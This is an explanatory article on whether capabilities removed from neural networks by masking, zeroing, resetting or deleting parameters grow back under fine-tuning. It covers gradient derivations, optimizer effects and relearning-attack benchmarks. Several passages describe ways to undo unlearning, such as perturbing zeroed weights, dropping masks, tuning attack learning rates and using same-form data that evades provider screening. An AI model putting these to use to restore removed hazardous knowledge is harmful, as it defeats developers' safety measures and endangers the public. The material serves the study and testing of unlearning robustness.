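# Zeroing, masking or deleting parameters: how fast a removed capability grows back in a neural network

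## What it means to remove a capability, and why it can return

A capability is a neural network's ability to do some kind of task, such as continuing a Korean text or multiplying two numbers. Researchers usually measure it by the network's error on examples from one domain. Large language models acquire their capabilities from enormous and mostly unfiltered collections of text, and some of these capabilities are unwelcome. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) lists private data, copyrighted passages and hazardous knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks among the things a developer may need to remove. The developer could train a new model on cleaned text, but would have to sort all of the text and repeat the whole training run. Researchers are therefore interested in removing capabilities from existing models.

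A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the most direct way to remove a capability is to find the parameters that support it and disable them. Masking multiplies them by zero whenever the model runs but keeps their stored values in the file. Zeroing overwrites the stored values with zeros, and resetting overwrites them with new random numbers. Excision deletes the parameters from the network entirely, which makes it smaller. A masked, a zeroed and an excised model can give the same output for every input. Their outputs may differ after further training, and a capability that seemed to be gone can come back, sometimes within a few training steps.

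### Inside a transformer block

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. It then passes the vectors through a stack of blocks, each of which adds something to them.

In a toy model, each vector has four numbers, while vectors in a real model have thousands. A block has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention part consists of several heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. For example, in "the capital of France is", a head can take information from the vector at "France" and add it to the vector at "is". The MLP works on one position at a time and consists of neurons, three in this toy block. Each neuron multiplies the vector's four numbers by its four incoming weights and sums the products. It then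 applies a simple function to the sum to get its activation. The most basic such function turns negative values into zero. The neuron multiplies its activation by each of its four outgoing weights, and the block adds the four products to the vector.

The incoming weights of all three neurons are stored in the file as one matrix, with a row for each neuron, and the outgoing weights as another, with a column for each neuron. Deleting a neuron removes its row and its column, which takes the toy MLP from 24 weights to 16. The vector still has four numbers, so the rest of the network still fits. Zeroing the same eight weights gives the same outputs but leaves the row and the column in the file.

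After the last block, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the text. A token given a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and a token given a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6. A model with no ability in Korean has a high loss on Korean text.

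Training lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight, the back-propagation algorithm computes a derivative, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (Hinton and Plaut, 1987) gives the simplest update rule, which is to subtract from each weight an amount proportional to its derivative. If a weight is 0.50, its derivative is 2 and the step size (the learning rate) is 0.01, the update moves it to 0.48. All the weights change at once, and the process repeats with the next batch of text. A weight's derivative depends on the signals that pass through it and on the weights further along the network, so two networks with equal outputs can have different derivatives.

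Pretraining applies this process to the large initial collection of text, and fine-tuning continues it on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose.

### Equal outputs, unequal weights

Removing a capability involves a forget set of examples that show the capability to remove and a retain set of examples that show the performance to preserve. Pruning removes parameters from a trained network, either individual weights or whole neurons and heads, and engineers mostly use it to make networks smaller and cheaper to run. Unlearning is the broader term for changing a trained model so that it loses a capability or the influence of some data. Many unlearning methods fine-tune the model, without deleting any parameters, so that its loss rises on the forget set and stays low on the retain set.

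Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, state the goal of unlearning in terms of outputs. The goal is to minimize some distance $D(p_u, p^*)$ between the output distribution $p_u$ of the unlearned model and the output distribution $p^*$ of a model retrained without the forget data.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, built a case in which that distance was close to zero. They trained a model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean as the capability to remove. They trained another model of the same design on the English alone, as a never-trained control (they call it an oracle) for measuring how quickly a model learns Korean for the first time. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model to match the control's output probabilities on both English and Korean text, until the two hardly differed. Judged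 by its outputs, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned Korean much faster than the control.

To test whether imperfect copying could explain the result, Lee and colleagues also trained a network with random initial weights to copy the same control in the same way. This network learned Korean at about the control's pace. The two copies had the same target and the same kind of training but started from different weights, so the difference in speed must come from something that survived in the bilingual model's weights. Arithmetic gave the same pattern, with multiplication and division as the forget set. These models are tiny by current standards, and the size of the gap may well be different in a large one, but the experiment shows that matching outputs does not guarantee removal.

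Removal could be safely defined in terms of the weights themselves. Shankar and colleagues define exact unlearning as a procedure that produces any given model with the same probability as retraining without the forget set would. Further training would then lead to the same distribution of results in both cases, because the starting points have the same distribution. Exact unlearning takes too much compute for large language models, and Shankar and colleagues found no method among those they reviewed that achieves it. Deleting parameters is no exception. Ren and colleagues distinguish methods that aim to remove knowledge from those that aim only to suppress its effects, and they class pruning as suppression.

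Outputs alone are weak evidence that a capability is gone, so researchers test a removal by fine-tuning the model to bring the capability back, which is called a relearning attack. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) uses a typical set-up, in which the model first unlearns a tenth of a dataset and the attack then fine-tunes it on a random tenth of the unlearned data. The score depends on how much of a forgotten answer, from the start, the model must be given before it can complete the rest. The comparison is a model that has seen only the retain set.

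Recovery can be nearly immediate. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a secret that an edit had suppressed returned to a probability above 0.90 after one to three training updates on the secret, depending on which part of the network the edit had changed. The unedited model needed two updates. A probe, a small classifier that works on a network's internal activations, had detected the secret perfectly in the edited model even while it was suppressed. A single secret is far easier to restore than a whole language, and the update counts are too small to rank the edited parts reliably.

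### Who can make the updates

A removed capability can grow back only if somebody updates the weights. Anyone who has downloaded a model with open weights can do so, on any data and for as long as they can afford the hardware. If the developer only masked the parameters, the file still contains the old values, and anyone who has it can restore the capability at once by removing the mask, without any training. A customer of a fine-tuning service has less freedom, because the provider runs the updates on the customer's examples and can screen the data or cap the number of steps. The developer also updates the model in every later round of training, and may bring a capability back unintentionally.

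A user who only sends prompts does not change the model's weights. Examples in a prompt affect the answers only for as long as the prompt lasts. Prompts such as jailbreaks may still draw out a capability that a removal method only hid, but this is a different failure from regrowth through training and needs a different test.

Shankar and colleagues sort attackers by what they know and can inspect. A black-box attacker can send prompts and read outputs, a gray-box attacker also knows details such as the architecture or the unlearning method, and a white-box attacker has the weights, gradients and activations. For regrowth, it is more useful to sort attackers by whether they can cause gradient updates, because a fine-tuning customer can run a relearning attack without seeing the weights.

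An attacker also may not need the forget set. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that a model recovered forgotten answers after fine-tuning on sentences with the same form as the forgotten ones but about different entities. Sentences about the same entities in another format did not have this effect. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, had pointed to shared topic as the main factor, so the question is not settled. If form matters most, a provider that screens uploads for forbidden subjects could miss the data that restores the answers. Unrelated data is not always enough, though. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, the probability of the suppressed secret was still below 0.0026 after fifty training steps on background text from the same domain.

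### Relearning as a test of memory

In 1885, the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced the use of relearning to detect leftover memory, and called the measure savings. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) gives an example: someone who needed 25 repetitions to learn a list, and needs 20 to relearn it a day later, has saved 5 out of 25, or 20%. Psychologists later found the measure rather unreliable, and improved versions measure relearning to a lower mark, such as half the list correct.

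Hinton and Plaut analysed a related effect in neural networks. They taught a small network 100 random pairings of inputs and outputs, and then five new pairings, which made it worse at the old ones. When they retrained the network on some of the old pairings, the rest improved nearly as much in the early stages, even when they retrained only ten of the 100. Because the pairings were random, learning one gives no information about another, so the explanation has to lie in the weights. Each pairing depends on many weights that it shares with other pairings, so an update that pushes those weights back towards their old values for one pairing tends to help the others.

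Hinton and Plaut calculated how large the effect should be in a very simple network, with inputs wired directly to the output and damage from random noise. If each input is on half the time, retraining one pairing gives any other pairing, on average, a quarter of the benefit of direct retraining. If 50 of the 100 pairings are retrained, each of the others gains 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 units, while each retrained pairing gains 1 + 49 × 0.25 = 13.25, a ratio of 0.94. With ten retrained, the ratio is 0.77. The effect fades as retraining goes on. Still, these numbers suggest that an attacker with a small sample of the forget set could recover more than that sample.

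Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, used Ebbinghaus's savings as a test for networks. Their network learned sums involving 1, then lost them while learning sums involving 2. They then trained it on the sums with 1 again, together with new sums involving 3. After three passes through the data, accuracy on the sums with 1 had risen from 12.5% to 86.3%. That rise alone is not evidence of a surviving memory, because over the first five passes the network did about equally well on the new sums with 3. The old sums showed an advantage only over 25 passes. Prior training probably caused it, since the two kinds of sum were equally easy to learn in a separate run from scratch.

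In these experiments the old weights had shifted but were all still there. Plaut (1992), in *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, removed connections from a network that mapped the spelling of 40 words to their meanings. One lesion removed 30% of the connections next to the spelling input, and the other removed 50% of the connections that clean up the meaning at the other end. Both brought performance down to about 20% correct. Plaut then retrained the network on half of the words. After the lesion at the meaning end, the retrained words passed 90% within 20 sweeps, and the other words rose from 20% to 68% without being retrained. After the lesion at the spelling end, the retrained words needed over 40 sweeps to pass 90%, and the others did not improve.

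Plaut's explanation is that words with similar meanings need similar cleaning up, so what the network relearns for one word is useful for the next. The connections near the spelling input lack this regularity, because words that look alike don't necessarily have similar meanings. *Relearning After Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Plaut, 1996) later extended this work towards a theory of rehabilitation for patients with brain damage.

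### Places and information

The two lesions reduced performance by about the same amount but left very different prospects of recovery. Judging a capability's removal from a modern model requires knowing whether the model still has places for the removed parameters and whether the rest of the network retains information about the capability.

Zeroing or resetting a neuron leaves its row and column in the matrices, and later updates may be able to fill them again. Excision removes the row and column, so there is nothing left to update, although someone who holds the weights could add new neurons. In either case, other neurons and heads may still compute most of what the capability relied on, and fine-tuning can use them to restore it through a different path.

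The two conditions can occur separately. The never-trained control of Lee and colleagues had all the places where the capability could form, but it had no training on Korean and had to learn the language from scratch. A model with a few hundred neurons excised has fewer such places, but it may have kept nearly everything that makes Korean quick to learn. The number of deleted parameters is therefore a poor guide to how long the capability will take to return. The question about places is easier to answer, because one can calculate exactly what the next update will do to a single neuron.

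## Masking, zeroing, resetting and deleting: what the next gradient updates do to each

A neuron's contribution to the output is its activation times its outgoing weights, so zeroing either the incoming or the outgoing side removes that contribution. Which side is zero matters only in training, because the derivative of a product with respect to one factor depends on the other factor.

### Two gradients for one neuron

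Let $h$ be the vector that a neuron reads, $u$ its incoming weights, $v$ its outgoing weights and $f$ its activation function. The neuron computes the sum $z = u \cdot h$ and adds $f(z)\,v$ to the vector that later layers read. Back-propagation supplies an error signal $g$, which gives the rate at which the loss $L$ would change if each number in that later vector rose slightly. The gradients (the lists of derivatives) for the two sets of weights are

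$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = f'(z)\,(v \cdot g)\,h, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = f(z)\,g,$$

where $f'(z)$ is the slope of the activation function at $z$. Evci, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2022), in *GradMax*, used these formulas to enlarge networks during training. Their method adds neurons whose incoming weights are zero, so that the output does not change, and picks the outgoing weights that make the first gradient as large as possible. The same equations apply when a removed neuron grows back.

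Suppose $f(0) = 0$ and the slope at zero is not zero. If only the outgoing weights are zero, then $v \cdot g = 0$, so the incoming weights don't change in the first update, but $f(z)\,g$ is generally not zero, so the outgoing weights do. If only the incoming weights are zero, the incoming weights change in the first update and the outgoing weights don't. If both are zero, each gradient contains a factor of zero, so neither changes. The same is true at every later update, so under plain gradient descent the neuron stays at zero throughout training, which has the same effect as deleting it.

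Training averages these gradients over a batch of examples, so the speed of regrowth depends on the data. A neuron that supported Korean tends to be active at the places in Korean text where its removal caused errors. Its activation is therefore correlated with the error signal, and the average gradient is large. On English text, the gradients from different examples are more likely to differ in sign and cancel.

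### A network with one neuron

In this example, a single neuron has the identity activation $f(z) = z$, an input of 1, an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3. The output is 6, which is also the target. The loss is half the squared difference between output and target, and the step size is 0.1. We remove the neuron's contribution, then train the network towards the target again.

If the outgoing weight is zero, the output is 0 and the error (output minus target) is −6. The derivative for the outgoing weight is the error times the incoming weight, or −12, so the update raises the outgoing weight from 0 to 1.2. The derivative for the incoming weight is the error times the outgoing weight, or 0, so the incoming weight stays at 2. The output is now 2 × 1.2 = 2.4. Both weights are now nonzero, so both grow from the second update on.

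| Treatment | Incoming and outgoing weight at the start | Output after one, two and three updates |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing weight zeroed | 2 and 0 | 2.4, 4.7, 6.0 |
| Incoming weight zeroed | 0 and 3 | 5.4, 6.2, 5.9 |
| Both reset to 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.03, 0.07, 0.17 |
| Both zeroed | 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Masked | 2 and 3, stored in the file | 0, 0, 0 (and 6 as soon as the mask is gone) |
| Deleted | none | 0, 0, 0 |

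The neuron with the zeroed incoming weight recovers fastest only because its surviving weight, 3, is the larger of the two. If the weights were swapped, the order would reverse. For a real model, it matters more that zeroing one side preserves the other, so fine-tuning has to relearn only the zeroed weights. A neuron without outgoing weights still detects what it learned to detect, and one without incoming weights keeps its output direction.

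A mask that multiplies the activation by zero also multiplies both gradients by zero, so the stored weights stay at 2 and 3 while the mask is on. Masked weights can change only if the updates bypass the mask, which some training code allows. For example, *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) describes a pruning method by Guo and colleagues that masks pruned weights when the network runs but keeps the full set of weights throughout training, and brings a weight back if it reaches a certain size.

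### Starting from small random values

Resetting is the slowest of the treatments that allow any regrowth, but the delay is modest. Near zero, each weight in the example gains 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 times the other weight per update, so two equal weights grow by a factor of about 1.6. If both weights start at 0.1, the output reaches 5.9 after eight updates. Shrinking the starting values a hundredfold, to 0.001, adds only about ten updates, because 1.6 to the tenth power is about 110.

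If a random reset gives the two weights opposite signs, each update still multiplies their sum by 1.6 and shrinks their difference to 0.4 of its size, so the weights soon have the same sign. Only exact opposites, such as 0.1 and −0.1, would shrink to zero.

The example understates how well resetting removes a capability. With one input and one output, a weight only has to become large enough. A neuron in a language model has thousands of incoming weights, and after a reset, training also has to recover the pattern the neuron had learned among them. This should take closer to the amount of training needed to learn the pattern from scratch, although the surrounding network may still make it easier to learn.

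Gradient noise, the variation in gradients from batch to batch, can also keep small weights near zero (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, *Stochastic Collapse*, 2023). Suppose a weight grows by a factor of 1.6 on one batch and shrinks by half on the next. The average factor is 1.05, but the weight still loses 20% every two updates, because 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. Training can therefore push a neuron to zero even when the neuron would reduce the loss on average. The effect is stronger with large step sizes and small batches. It probably gives little protection against somebody who fine-tunes on a narrow forget set, because most batches then push the same neurons in the same direction.

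### Biases, ReLU and batch normalisation

Chen and colleagues proved that if a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, they stay at zero whatever the batches, batch size and step size. Their proof covers feed-forward networks trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and they expect much of the theory to carry over to transformers. The proof requires the neuron's bias, a constant that some networks add to the weighted sum, to be zero. It also requires an activation function with $f(0) = 0$. Most common activation functions meet this condition, including ReLU (which turns negative values into zero) and its smooth relatives GELU and SiLU.

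Suppose someone zeroes both weights in the example but leaves a bias of 1. The neuron's activation is then 1 on every input. It contributes nothing at first because its outgoing weight is zero, but the gradient for that weight is −6. Over the next three updates, the output rises to 0.6, 1.9 and 4.7. Evci and colleagues used this setup to grow new neurons. Learning sped up after the first step, although the method did worse than their main one. Many recent language models have no biases in their MLPs, but in a model that does, removal has to include the biases.

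For ReLU, the slope is 0 below zero and 1 above it, and the software has to assign a value at exactly zero. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, found that this value, which should hardly matter in theory, changed the computed gradients around half of the time at the usual 32-bit precision. It determines whether a neuron with zeroed incoming weights and no bias can regrow, since the neuron's sum is exactly zero on every input. If the slope is 0, the usual choice, the neuron never regrows, even if its outgoing weights are intact. A slope of 1 lets it start regrowing at once, and Evci and colleagues had to set ReLU's slope at zero to 1 for their method to work. GELU and SiLU have a slope of one half at zero, so neurons that use them also regrow, but with a smaller first step.

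Batch normalisation, common in image networks, rescales each neuron's sum so that it varies by a standard amount across a batch. If the incoming weights are zero, the sum does not vary, and the layer divides by a tiny constant included to prevent division by zero. Evci and colleagues point out that this makes the first gradient very large. After one update the weights are no longer zero, and the layer then scales the activation up to full strength, however small the weights are. Resetting incoming weights to small values therefore causes almost no delay in such a network. Batch normalisation also adds a learned constant after rescaling, which can revive a neuron in the same way as a bias. Language models mostly normalise the whole vector that a block reads, which does not selectively amplify one weak neuron.

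### Gated MLPs and attention heads

Llama and many other recent models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron has two sets of incoming weights, $p$ and $q$. The neuron's activation is $\mathrm{SiLU}(p \cdot h) \times (q \cdot h)$, and its outgoing weights $v$ multiply this product. The output depends on all three sets of weights, and the gradient for each set contains the other two. If one set is zero, it regrows at the next update. If any two are zero, all three gradients vanish. A gated neuron therefore stays dead when both of its incoming sets are zero, even if its outgoing weights are unchanged.

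*LLaMA Pro* (2024) describes this case in adding new blocks to Llama 2. An earlier method made new blocks inactive by zeroing the scale of the normalisation step before each MLP. In Llama, this feeds zeros into both branches of the gated MLP, so the gradient for the scale is also zero and the scale never changes. *LLaMA Pro* instead zeroes the output matrices of the attention part and the MLP. The other factors stay intact, so these matrices still receive gradients.

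The third factor also changes how fast small weights grow. Suppose the one-neuron network instead multiplies three equal weights together, with the same target and step size. Each weight now gains 0.6 times the product of the other two per update. Growing from 0.001 to 0.1 takes about 1,650 updates, compared with ten in the ordinary network. With a real SiLU the number roughly doubles, because the SiLU's slope at zero is one half. Resetting a gated neuron to very small values could therefore delay its return considerably under plain gradient descent. But few people fine-tune language models that way, and the usual optimizers remove most of this delay.

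Gates can also stall learning when a token's starting vector, or embedding, is almost zero, as *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) reports. But in Llama-3.1-8B, whose first layer is ordinary attention, the gradient on such an embedding stayed between 56 and 98 while the embedding's size varied over thirty orders of magnitude. Shrinking the embeddings of forbidden words is therefore unlikely to slow relearning much in a standard transformer.

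An attention head has four matrices. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head reads from, the value matrix determines what it takes from them, and its part of the output matrix writes the result into the vector. The value and output matrices play the roles of incoming and outgoing weights, so the head regrows at the next update if only the output part is zeroed, but not if the value part is zeroed too. Zeroing only the queries and keys makes the head average over all the positions it can see, rather than switching it off. The head stays that way because the gradient for the queries contains the keys as a factor, and vice versa, so both gradients are zero.

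Many language models make groups of attention heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Zeroing the values to remove one head would damage the others in its group. Zeroing only that head's queries and its part of the output matrix leaves it computing an average of the shared values, so its output weights start growing at the next update. Deleting the head's queries and output weights is therefore a stronger removal than zeroing them.

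### Optimizers, weight decay and adapters

Weight decay, which many training recipes include, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update. It leaves weights of exactly zero unchanged. It slightly slows growth near zero, and a neuron that would otherwise grow very weakly may shrink instead. Decay can also shrink masked weights if the code applies it to them. *LLaMA Pro* used a step size of 0.0002 and a decay of 0.1. If the optimizer multiplies the two, as is common, a masked weight loses about 2% of its value in 1,000 updates, so the old values would survive any short fine-tuning run.

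Most optimizers also use earlier gradients. Momentum, for example, adds a decaying average of past gradients to each update. If a developer zeroes a neuron in the middle of a training run and leaves this average in place, the next update moves the weights off zero even though their current gradients are zero. In the one-neuron network, a leftover average of −1 for each weight and a decay factor of 0.9 would move both weights to 0.09, and they would grow from there. To prevent this, the developer also has to clear the optimizer's stored averages for the removed weights. Someone who downloads the finished model normally starts with no stored averages, so the problem does not arise.

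The Adam optimizer divides each weight's average gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients, so even a tiny gradient moves the weight by about the full step size, as long as the gradient is well above Adam's built-in constant (commonly a hundred-millionth). A gradient of exactly zero still produces no movement. In the one-neuron network, Adam with a step size of 0.1 would take two weights reset to 0.001 to about 0.101 in one update, while plain gradient descent needs ten updates. The long delay for gated neurons shrinks in the same way. Any protection from small values therefore depends on the optimizer, which an attacker chooses.

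Low-rank adapters (LoRA) make fine-tuning more efficient by freezing a weight matrix $W$ and training only two thin matrices, whose product $BA$ is added to it. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) explains that the product has to start at zero so that fine-tuning begins from the original model, but that starting both $A$ and $B$ at zero would prevent all learning. The default is a random $A$ and a zero $B$. *SPP* (2024), which introduces a method for fine-tuning pruned language models, tested the corresponding choices for its own pair of added factors on LLaMA-7B. The factors stayed at zero throughout training when both started there, but learned normally when only one did.

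Adapters can revive a neuron that ordinary fine-tuning would leave dead. This happens in an ordinary MLP with GELU activations when a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero and both matrices have default adapters. The adapter changes each neuron's outgoing weights by $B$ times that neuron's column of $A$, which is random even for the dead neuron. In the first update, the gradients of the live neurons change $B$, which gives the dead neuron some outgoing weights. Its incoming weights then receive a gradient and change in the second update. The first outgoing weights are arbitrary, so nothing of the old neuron comes back, but the neuron can be trained again. A gated neuron with both sets of incoming weights at zero stays dead under the same adapters, because the gradient for each set is zero when the other set is zero. This follows from the formulas, but it would be worth checking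 on a real model before relying on it, particularly since a fine-tuning service may use adapters without telling its customers.

### Editing the file before training

All of this assumes that the attacker trains the model as it is, but someone who has the weights can edit them first. Adding random noise of size 0.001 to the zeros takes one line of code, hardly changes the output and turns a dead neuron into one that has been reset to small values. Gradient descent stays at zero if it starts exactly there, but a small change to the weights is enough to make it leave.

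Deletion can be undone in much the same sense. *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures* (Gesmundo and Maile, 2023) gives recipes for adding neurons, heads or whole layers to a transformer without changing its output. New MLP neurons get arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. By the gradient formulas, they can start learning at the next update. Evci and colleagues started with an image classifier at a quarter of its full width and grew it back by adding neurons during training. It reached 68.6% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, compared with 55.0% for a network that stayed narrow and 70.8% for one that was wide from the beginning.

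*LLaMA Pro* did something similar with a language model, adding eight blocks to the 32 in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. It froze the original blocks and trained the new ones on 80 billion tokens of code and mathematics. The score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 13.1% to 28.7%. The new blocks were copies of existing ones apart from their output matrices, so the result does not measure the value of empty capacity, but it does show that an attacker can enlarge a model that is too small.

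Deleting a neuron and zeroing all its parameters give nearly the same protection against someone with full access to the weights, because both erase the neuron's old values and new capacity is easy to add. But deletion depends on fewer conditions. Zeroing lasts only if the developer has also dealt with the biases, the normalisation constants and the optimizer's memory, and if later training does not use the wrong kind of adapter. A deleted row requires none of these checks, and anyone can confirm the deletion from the shape of the matrix. The concern about whether zeroing lasts also applies to systems such as SGTM and GRAM, which gather a capability in chosen parts of a network during training and then zero those parts or switch them off.

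### Single zeros among live neurons

Most pruning methods remove scattered weights and leave the neurons at both ends working, so gradient updates can regrow the zeroed weights. The derivative for an incoming weight is its input times the error signal at the neuron, and the weight itself is not a factor in that product. Suppose a neuron has incoming weights of 0.5 and 0, with inputs of 2 and 4, and the loss falls at a rate of 1 as the neuron's sum rises. The derivative for the zero weight is then −4, and an update with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.4. With the same error signal, the derivative would also be −4 if the weight were 0.7. Every zeroed weight can therefore regrow even in a model with half of its weights at zero, while a few hundred neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero stay dead.

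Han, Mao and colleagues (2016), in *DSD*, used this regrowth to improve networks. They trained a network, set the smallest weights in each layer to zero, and trained the rest while holding those weights at zero. Then they released those weights and trained the whole network at a tenth of the original step size. In the image classifier GoogLeNet, the released weights spread around zero, while the distribution of the others hardly changed. The error rate was 31.1% for the original network, 30.6% for the pruned one and 30.0% after the last stage. Continued training without pruning reached 30.2%, so most of the improvement came from training for longer. In VGG-16, another image classifier, the error fell from 31.5% to 27.2%, while continued training reached only 29.3%.

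These experiments confirm that scattered zeros regrow, but they are weak evidence of how fast a removed capability returns, because Han and colleagues pruned the weights that mattered least, and the pruned networks were already slightly better than the originals. Removing a capability means zeroing the weights that matter most for it, so the error signal on the forget set should push those weights much harder.

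### Zeros in working systems

Engineers often start training with one-sided zeros, so the prediction about them is easy to test. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) zeroes the second matrix of each MLP in a transformer at the start of training, and derives that the MLP becomes active after a single update. In *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026), language models whose attention and MLP output matrices started at zero ended with a lower loss than models whose output matrices started at small random values. One-sided zeros therefore don't hinder learning in a transformer, and may even help it slightly.

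ControlNet is an add-on that lets an image generator follow a sketch or an outline. Zhang and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, built it from a trainable copy of part of the generator, with a layer of zeros before the copy and another after it, so the add-on has no effect on the images at first. They derive the gradient of a zero layer and show that its weights become nonzero after one update if its input is nonzero. Both zero layers can learn because the copy between them also receives the generator's own signal. This gives the second layer a nonzero input, so its weights change in the first update, and the first layer's weights can change in the next. Two zero layers in a row block each other's learning only if nothing else feeds the path between them. Zeroing the first and last layers of a long circuit therefore does not disable it permanently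 if the layers between have other inputs.

Filter pruning allows a direct comparison between zeroed weights that are allowed to regrow and zeroed weights that are not. A filter is the set of incoming weights for one channel of an image network, and a channel is roughly equivalent to a neuron. Hard pruning deletes the chosen filters or holds them at zero. *Soft Filter Pruning for Accelerating Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (He, Kang and colleagues, 2018) introduced soft pruning, which sets the smallest filters to zero after each pass through the data and then trains them along with the rest. They become nonzero again during the next pass because their outgoing weights are mostly intact. After the last pass, the method deletes whichever filters are then smallest. *Asymptotic Soft Filter Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2018) describes a version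 that prunes only a few filters at first and more later, so that the network loses less information at once.

Cai, An and Xu (2020), in *GHFP*, show that hard pruning can be written as soft pruning with the gradient multiplied by a mask, which cancels the update for every pruned filter. Soft pruning did badly when it removed a large share of the filters. With 60% of the filters removed from a trained 56-layer network, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.7%, while a version that gradually switched from soft to hard pruning kept 92.5%. They suggest that soft pruning never narrows the network down, so the final deletion changes it abruptly. If so, the regrown filters were contributing to the network's accuracy again by the time they were deleted.

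*The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) states that parameters with a value of zero stay unchanged under most unlearning algorithms, which seems to contradict all of this. The same mask probably explains the statement. The paper uses hard pruning, in which the pruned parameters are frozen, and its update formula multiplies the whole update by the pruning mask, so the code keeps the zeros at zero. Even without the mask, a small movement might go unnoticed in this set-up, because the weights to restore are chosen by size and a weight that has only just left zero is still among the smallest. The paper's method unfreezes the pruned parameters and gives them nonzero starting values before it runs the unlearning algorithm. If a pruned model's zeros are unchanged after fine-tuning, it is worth first checking whether the training code applied a mask, because an attacker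 can leave the mask out.

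## Measuring how fast a removed capability comes back

The gradient formulas show which removed weights can change at the next update. Fine-tuning also changes the neurons and heads that were not removed, so the formulas alone can't show how long the whole model needs to recover a capability. To measure this, a tester copies the model, fine-tunes the copy to restore the capability, and regularly evaluates it on text from the forget domain that was not used in fine-tuning. The result depends heavily on choices the tester makes before fine-tuning begins.

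### Setting up the attack

Fine-tuning on the forget set simulates an attacker who has the removed material. Fine-tuning on other text from the same domain simulates one who has only similar material, and fine-tuning on unrelated text shows whether a customer could restore the capability by accident. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of data on Llama models that had unlearned a set of invented facts. The score was the share of a forgotten answer that the model could complete when given the beginning. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the score was 0.05 after unlearning with RMU, a method that pushes the model's internal activations on forget text towards a random vector. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone raised it to 0.12, on the forget set alone to 0.14, and on both together to 0.76. Each attack made one pass through its data, so the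 combined attack also ran for longer, which may explain part of the jump. Still, a tester who had tried only the forget set would have thought the removal fairly robust.

The tester can set the budget in updates, tokens or computing time, and has to decide whether repeated text counts again. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), which introduced GRAM, gave the attacker only about half a million tokens but allowed up to 200 passes over them, so the model could process 105 million tokens. This setup represents an attacker who is short of data. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a study of suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining, used fresh text at every update and normally stopped after 100 updates, or about 4 million tokens, which represents an attacker who is short of computing power.

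A model can look robust because the attack used the wrong learning rate. Glarou and Jaggi tried a range of rates on each model and kept the one that reached the target soonest, after checking that the next lower and next higher rates did worse. In small models trained with a version of Adam, the best rate was 0.0005 for a model trained on filtered text and 0.001 for one with suppressed medical knowledge. The optimizer matters too, since attacks using Adam were slower on models pretrained with Muon, a newer optimizer. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) tries three learning rates and reports the highest score from any of them. The comparison models need the same search, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

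The attack ends when the model reaches a target, usually the original model's loss on held-out text from the forget domain. This target is useful only if the text is a good test of the capability. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned their models on medical papers from PubMed until they matched the PubMed loss of a model pretrained on unfiltered web text. A 521-million-parameter model pretrained with most medical documents removed matched it after about 120,000 tokens. But its loss on the correct answers to medical questions had risen from 1.37 to 1.54 above the unfiltered model's. It had probably learned how PubMed papers are written rather than much medicine, so it is worth testing the recovered model on a task as well.

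### Relearning cost and the compute ratio

The relearning cost is the amount of fine-tuning needed to reach the target. If $L_t(M)$ is the held-out loss of model $M$ after $t$ tokens of the best attack found, and $\ell^*$ is the target loss, the cost is

$$C(M,\ell^*) = \min\{t : L_t(M) \le \ell^*\}.$$

If the model never reaches the target, the tester knows only that the cost is above the budget.

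*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), which introduced SGTM, measured how much retraining it took to restore biology knowledge in a model trained on Wikipedia. After unlearning with RMU, the model returned to its original biology loss within 50 updates, or 13 million tokens of biology text. Models trained on Wikipedia without the biology articles needed 325 to 350 updates, or 85 to 92 million tokens. That is about 700 times as many tokens as the filtered model needed in the PubMed test, so token counts from different studies are not comparable. One likely reason for the difference is that the target loss in the Wikipedia test came from a model trained on the same kind of article, which makes it harder to match.

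*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) instead adds up the model's error on the forget set over 100 passes of relearning. This method doesn't require a target level of performance, but a model that relearns slowly at first can get the same total as one that relearns slowly near the end.

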